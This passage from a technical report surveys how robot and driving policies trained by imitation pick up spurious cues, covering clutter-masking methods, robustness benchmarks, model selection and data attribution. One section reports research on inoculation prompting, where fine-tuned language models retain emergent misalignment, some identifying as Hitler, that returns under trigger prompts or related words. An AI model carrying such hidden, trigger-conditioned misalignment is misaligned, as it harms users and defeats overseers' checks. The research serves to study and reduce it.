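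Hancock and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. Octo, a small policy, put a carrot on a plate 67% of the time in a clean scene. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered this rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it. Painting out everything on GPT-4o's list, without checking the policy's sensitivity, did not restore it. Octo was trained on cluttered kitchens, and Hancock and colleagues think a fully cleared scene resembled its training data less than one with a few objects left in. With OpenVLA, a larger policy, distractors lowered success from 100% to about 60%, and both methods recovered 20 to 25 percentage points.

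GPT-4o's list often missed the pot lids on the stove, which may be why OpenVLA didn't fully recover. Erasing the object the robot needs is a worse mistake, and Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*. Their method takes the target and the destination from the instruction, such as "spoon" and "towel", and searches the image for these and for a list of possible distractors, such as forks and spatulas. It paints out the distractors but protects the target, the destination and the robot.

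A segmentation model asked to find a spoon may also return a spatula. Song and colleagues therefore score each candidate by the model's confidence that it is the target minus its confidence that it is a distractor. A spatula rated 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula gets −0.3, and a real spoon should score higher. In simulation, with 18 kitchen objects similar to the spoon on the table, π0's success rose from 43.0% to 77.5%. Without this check, success reached only 65.0%, because the method sometimes painted out the real spoon. Realistic backgrounds mattered even more, since success was only 56.5% when the method filled the gaps with a flat average color.

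On a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, the edited images consistently made the policy worse. Unedited clutter had at first helped slightly on this task, perhaps because the training scenes were also full of objects. The list of distractors is also a form of advance knowledge, since the method removes only the objects on it.

Some instructions make sense only if the other objects stay visible. A robot can't identify the second cup from the left if the other cups have been painted out. *IA-VLA* (2025) raises this objection and highlights the relevant objects with a semi-transparent mask instead. *PEEK* (2025) has a vision-language model draw a gripper path and a mask, and lists the model's annotation errors among its limitations. *StageCraft* (2026) shows a vision-language model recorded attempts by the policy, asks which objects seem to cause failures, and physically removes them.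 These recordings are better evidence of what affects the policy than the image alone, but they require trial runs.

### Masking during training as well

Editing images only at deployment has a more basic limit, which doesn't show up in these experiments because the distractors were new objects with no link to the expert's action. Suppose a driving policy has learned to brake when the dashboard lamp is on. A vision-language model correctly marks the lamp as irrelevant, the sensitivity check confirms that the policy depends on it, and the software paints it out. The policy then never brakes because it never sees a lit lamp. Removing the cue at deployment makes the policy use the real cause only if it has already learned to do so, which requires the cue to be missing during training too.

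Vo and colleagues do mask the training images. Their method, OBEYED-VLA, outlines and numbers every object. Given the instruction, a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, picks the numbers of the objects involved in the task. The method then crops those objects from the main camera's image and gives the crops to Qwen3-VL, which uses them to find the same objects in the wrist camera's image. The method blacks out everything else and replaces the remaining colors with an estimated depth map. They fine-tuned π0 on these masked images, using the same 2,000 single-object demonstrations as for the unmasked policies.

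| What π0 receives | Familiar objects in clutter | Instructions such as "the left object" | New objects in clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full camera images | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Masked color, each camera handled separately | 71% | 37% | 57% |
| Masked color, objects matched across cameras | 83% | 70% | 70% |
| Masked depth, each camera handled separately | 69% | 43% | 69% |
| Masked depth, objects matched across cameras | 85% | 73% | 78% |

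When the requested object was absent, the masked policies correctly did nothing about 95% of the time, compared with at most 40% for the unmasked ones.

The demonstrations still fit the rule "pick up whatever is on the table", and the masked policy may well have learned it. The rule is now harmless because the only object left to pick up after masking is the one Qwen3-VL chose. OBEYED-VLA moves the job of following instructions to Qwen3-VL, which was already good at it, more than it teaches the policy to follow them.

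Mask quality therefore limits the policy's performance. The table shows this indirectly. When Qwen3-VL had to find "the left object" from the wrist camera alone, it tended to pick a conspicuous wrong object, and success fell from 73% to 43%. In dense clutter, the outlines of two neighboring objects can also merge, so the policy sees both. The clean training scenes contained almost no such errors, so the policy was not trained to handle them.

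A vision-language model can mark an object that no designer thought of, which is an advantage over a hand-written list. But like *STORM*, it can leave out a cause that the instruction doesn't mention. The policy could also still learn shortcuts based on the camera angle from whatever the mask leaves visible, although depth maps and tight masks would remove some of the information these shortcuts rely on.

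### Fine-tuning a language model is also cloning

Language models have a closely related problem. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with answers that people have accepted, and train the model to reproduce the answers. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt $x$ and an accepted answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training maximizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

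This is the behavior cloning objective from the beginning of the report, with the next token as the action and the prompt plus the answer so far as the observation. At deployment, the model conditions on its own earlier tokens instead of the expert's, so errors can compound as they do for a driving policy trained by behavior cloning.

Spurious cues carry over as well. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its best customer-service chats, in which customers who suggested a diagnosis were nearly always right. The answers in those chats then fit "agree with the customer" as well as "check the facts". Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to rely on such cues. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent trained on factual questions that always came with a web-index tag. Adding the tag to school math problems raised the agent's rate of pointless web searches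 from 0.9% to 40.1%.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

To reduce an unwanted behavior, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds a request for it to the training prompts and leaves the request out at deployment. In one experiment, the training answers contained insecure code. Fine-tuning on such code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When the training prompts included the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the fine-tuned model did not show this effect under ordinary prompts.

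A simple example shows why this might work. Suppose the model starts with a malice level of 0 and the training answers fit best at a level of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the level to 1. If the added line already raises it to 0.8, training has to supply only the other 0.2, which is what remains when the line is removed. If this is right, a stronger prompt should protect better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work by Wichers and colleagues that found such a correlation.

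Another interpretation fits the rest of the evidence at least as well. The added line accompanies the bad behavior in every training example, so the model can learn to behave badly when the line is present. The designer deliberately plants a spurious cue and then removes it at deployment. As with the brake light, the behavior that depends on the cue disappears with it, but here the designer intended that.

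However, the behavior is still there and can come back. In *Inoculation Prompting*, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, and prompts that only mentioned writing code did so to some degree. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models could learn to identify as Adolf Hitler. After inoculation, none did so without a system prompt, but 90% did when the inoculation prompt was put back. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models without inoculation, but their rate rose to 13% under some test prompts. In other models from that paper, even the prompt "Adopt a HHH LLM character" (HHH means helpful, honest and harmless) increased misalignment.

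*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to tie the behavior to an invented word that users would never type, but related ordinary words still triggered it. Mentioning "quarantine" raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51, and "simulation" raised it to 0.43. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts best revive a behavior when they put the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training, and that this similarity predicts revival better than similar wording does. A designer therefore can't find all the triggers by searching for paraphrases.

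Adding a few good examples helps to pin down what the model should do without the cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only for examples that mix good and bad behavior, and trains on a small clean set with neutral prompts. Somebody has to identify the clean examples, though. The paper also mentions *preventative steering*, which works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass on. During fine-tuning, developers add a vector $v$ that pushes the model toward the unwanted trait, and at deployment they take it away:

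$$h_{\text{training}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{deployment}} = h$$

A common way to find such a vector is to average the activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. The logic is the same as with the added line, since training puts less pressure on the model to learn a trait that the vector already supplies. CofactVLA instead subtracts the suspect directions from its image features. Subtraction keeps a model from using those directions at all, which is a problem if a good answer also needs them.

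All of these methods require someone to suspect a particular trait first. That person doesn't have to find the trait in the data, because naming it, as in "malicious", can be enough if the model has learned what the word means. However, *Inoculation Adapters* reports that its prompts often failed to bring out the trait, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests, and that they were weak for traits that are hard to elicit in the first place. A separate adapter, a small add-on network trained to show the trait, needs examples instead of words. The customer-service company could write "You always agree with the customer" into its training prompts, but only after noticing that agreement was a risk.

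Naming the trait may be less essential than it seems. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Riché and Warncke attribute part of the benefit to having a fixed prompt during training, regardless of its content. That part would apply to an unsuspected trait too. However, *Don't Inoculate Everything* cites the same researchers for the finding that desired traits can also come to depend on the prompt. A model trained this way might therefore lose good habits along with bad ones when the prompt is removed.

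## Selecting and testing a policy without knowing the cue

Even when a training method uses no knowledge of the spurious cue, someone has to choose its settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and decide whether the finished policy is good enough to use. Both decisions rest on a test, and that test can rely on knowledge of the cue.

### Why held-out demonstrations favor the wrong policy

Held-out demonstrations come from the same expert as the training data, so they contain the same spurious cue. In the earlier example with the poor camera, the policy that follows the brake light scores 95% on them and the other policy scores 90%, however many demonstrations the designer holds out.

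Park and colleagues checked this in Pong with the previous action drawn on the screen. They held out five expert demonstrations and compared a plain clone's accuracy on them with its score in the game. Accuracy did not rise and fall with the score, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. They therefore trained every policy for a fixed 1,000 passes through the data and reported the final version. This is only one game, but the result fits the earlier experiments in which adversarial training raised both prediction error and reward.

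A designer who knows the cue can fix the test by separately scoring the frames where the pedestrian has just appeared or left. The brake light is always wrong in those frames, so a policy that follows it scores 0%, while one that follows the camera still scores 90%. But a designer who doesn't suspect that the policy repeats the previous action would have little reason to score those frames separately.

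### How knowledge enters through an experiment

Researchers often add a cue to the data themselves so that they know which feature is spurious. Park and colleagues drew previous actions on Atari frames, and Bica and colleagues added noise variables to control tasks and patient records. The doctors never saw the added variables, so these can't have influenced their decisions. It is harder to tell which of the original features in a patient's record are spurious. A blood test ordered just before ventilation might have prompted the decision to ventilate, or it might only show that the doctor was already worried.

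Planted cues also tend to suit the method being tested. The number on the Atari screen takes up one small area, which helps a method that hides parts of the image. Bica and colleagues used variables whose link to the action differed in each training environment, and their method relies on that difference to detect them. Such experiments show that a method can work when its assumptions hold, but not how often real cues satisfy those assumptions. Tests on unmodified games avoid this problem, but then nobody knows which cues a better policy has stopped using.

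Choosing settings by test reward also brings in knowledge of the deployment conditions, but less visibly. Suppose a designer trains 20 versions of a driving policy, some following the lamp and others the camera, and keeps the one that drives best. Picking one of 20 conveys at most 4.3 bits about the deployment conditions, but choosing between two cues takes only one. Seo and colleagues tuned their leakage penalty this way, and Wen and colleagues did the same with their keyframe weights. Park and colleagues kept OREO's default settings, even though a higher masking rate did better on the eight games where they tried it.

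A test's results also depend on what the designer changes. Moving the camera can expose a policy that relies on the viewpoint but not one that relies on a dashboard lamp. The designer must also know how the policy should react to each change, since it should ignore a new tablecloth but respond to a new instruction.

### Invariance methods under fixed selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the selection rule matters. They compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM, on seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several groups of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and they held out one group at a time for testing. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

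Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used three rules to choose among the settings. The first uses held-out data from the training groups, which are a good guide only if the test group resembles those groups. The second leaves out each training group in turn, which assumes that new groups differ from the old ones in much the same way as the old ones differ from each other. The third uses data from the test group itself, which they don't consider a valid way to benchmark methods. The table shows average accuracy on the test groups.

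| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training groups | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training group left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test group | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, where color is the planted cue, IRM had a large advantage only when its settings were chosen using data from the test group. The earlier example of two fleets shows why. On held-out frames from both fleets, a policy that follows the lamp is right 85% of the time, and one that uses the camera is right 75% of the time. Training on one fleet and testing on the other gives the same averages. The camera policy does better only on the cars used at deployment, where the lamp is usually wrong.

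Under every rule, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average across the seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did so well because they used larger networks, varied the training images and tuned carefully. But the overall average is weak evidence about cues like the brake light, because in the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, the groups differ in how the images look, though probably not in how an image relates to its label.

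*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes poor model selection to spurious correlations in the validation data. The problem remains open, and *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses accuracy on held-out training groups as its baseline selection rule.

The alternatives have done no better in later comparisons. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found none that significantly outperformed ordinary training when settings were chosen using held-out data from the training groups. The largest gain was 0.8 points, and several methods did significantly worse than ordinary training in one of the two kinds of test. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the 2020 result with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. All this evidence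 comes from classification, where a model's mistakes don't affect its later inputs.

### Changing the scene to look for unsuspected cues

Even when the policy controls the robot, a benchmark can resemble the training data too closely, as held-out demonstrations do. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the standard LIBERO tests repeat the training tasks with barely visible shifts in object positions, so a policy can score over 90% by replaying memorized movements.

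The researchers changed the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings, and ran 50 episodes per task. Success fell to zero in some settings. When objects moved in one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 always failed, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. In one scene, they removed the bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to pick up, and the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was just "xxx". No demonstration had taught the robot to refuse, so fetching the bottle isn't clearly a mistake, but it shows how little the instruction contributed.

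*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger suite of 10,030 tasks with seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for two policies, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 94.2% and 97.1% on the unaltered tasks.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 79.5% |
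| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 53.6% | 69.6% |

A policy can score well here without relying on the right things. OpenVLA-OFT performed fairly well with reworded instructions, but Fei and colleagues, like Fang and colleagues, found that it largely ignores instructions. A test for spurious cues therefore needs input changes that should alter the policy's action as well as changes that shouldn't.

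Low scores are also ambiguous. Moving the camera may lower a policy's score because the policy used the viewpoint as a cue, or only because the images look unfamiliar. Fei and colleagues learned more by testing two kinds of layout change separately. Adding extra objects barely affected several models, but moving the target object sharply lowered their scores, which suggests that these models had memorized its position.

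Testing one change at a time can also make a policy look more robust than it is. If one change leaves 80% of the original success rate and another leaves 75%, the two together should leave 60% if their effects are independent. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of six of the changes and consistently found lower success rates than this calculation predicts.

They also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 new successful recordings with varied scenes. Overall success reached 79.5%, compared with 67.9% for a version trained on the ordinary tasks. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was changed. This training isn't offline, and it targets the same kinds of change as the test.

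More recent policies do much better without such data. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations alone. It reports 96.2% with changed starting poses, but camera changes and large rearrangements remain difficult. It also reports 85.7% for π0.5, well above the 69.1% reported for CofactVLA, which was built on π0.5. Training and testing may have differed between the two papers, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that CofactVLA's corrections help on these tasks.

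Fei and colleagues chose the seven kinds of change after reviewing earlier benchmarks. The suite can reveal a cue that a policy's designer never suspected, but only if someone else has already thought to vary it.

### Using physics to audit a driving planner

CADET, the audit of driving planners by Guo and colleagues, doesn't need a list of suspected cues. In its simplest form, its score for object $i$ is

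$$\text{score}_i = I_i\,(1-\rho_i), \qquad \rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i)\cdot \omega_i$$

$I_i$ is the shift in the plan when the object disappears, divided by the largest such shift in the scene. The physical plausibility $\rho_i$ combines the detector's confidence $c_i$, the object's overlap $\pi_i$ with the car's path, the urgency $\tau_i$ of a possible collision, and a weight $\omega_i$ for the type of object. The audit flags objects that score above 0.5 unless their plausibility is 0.6 or more.

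The artificial benchmark mentioned earlier has 400 scenes and a simple planner that Guo and colleagues programmed to brake for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. Mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.79. Vehicles in or entering the car's path were nearly as influential (0.76), but their plausibility of 0.78 kept their score low. A test for influence that varied with the weather had an F1 score of only 0.14, compared with CADET's 0.92. The weather test couldn't detect the mailboxes because the planner braked for them in all weather.

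This is another planted-cue benchmark that suits the method, because its cues are roadside objects, which the physics score can rule out. CADET examines only objects that the planner detects around the car, so it would miss cues such as a dashboard light or the car's own past motion. Guo and colleagues also note that it can miss a shortcut spread thinly over many objects.

The researchers also found that a stability test in their own evaluation was circular. The test deletes every object with a low physics score and checks whether the plan changes, so a filter that has already deleted those objects automatically scores a perfect 1.00, even if it deleted the wrong ones. They instead inserted a new irrelevant object, and CADET's deletions raised stability on this test from 0.82 to 0.97. Stability alone still rewards deleting most of the scene. A filter that deleted everything physically implausible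 scored 0.99, but it removed 67% of all objects, compared with 13% for CADET.

The earlier finding that an irrelevant object can move SparseDrive's plan as much as a relevant one comes from 81 frames. It overstates the problem by comparing the most influential of roughly 40 irrelevant objects per frame (an average shift of 0.048) with an average relevant object (0.046). The real frames also have no labels showing which objects are irrelevant, so the researchers had to use the circular measure of stability. They did not test whether the planner drove better.

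### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, start from what goes wrong when the policy acts. They train a policy, run it several times, and label each rollout $\tau$ as a success ($R=1$) or a failure ($R=-1$). They then estimate how each demonstration $\xi$ affected the outcomes:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

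Here $T$ is the length of the rollout. The term $\psi$ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$ if training gave slightly more weight to the recorded action $a$ in situation $s$. The calculation uses the network's gradients, so it doesn't require retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed rollouts more likely get low scores, and the method discards them before training a new policy.

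In the Bookshelf test, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background. The background was always white at test time, and the original policy often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, succeeding 44% of the time. After the method selected demonstrations using 25 rollouts, success rose to 84%. Each rate comes from only 25 test runs (11 and 21 successes).

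An alternative that learned to distinguish the situations in successful and failed rollouts identified the stacked book as the source of failure. The book was present when the robot failed, but it was a real cause of the right action. CUPID instead reduced the number of horizontal pulls recorded against white. In another task, where every rollout of the original policy failed, CUPID still raised success to 84–88%.

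Users of CUPID don't have to know that the background is spurious, but they do have to run the robot where the background misleads it and judge the results. If white backgrounds had appeared only with horizontal pulls in the rollouts, as they usually did in the demonstrations, the policy could have succeeded by relying on the background. Because CUPID needs these rollouts, it isn't offline, although it collects no new demonstrations. Like reweighting, it could not have broken the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls if the demonstrations had included no vertical pulls of a book against a white background.
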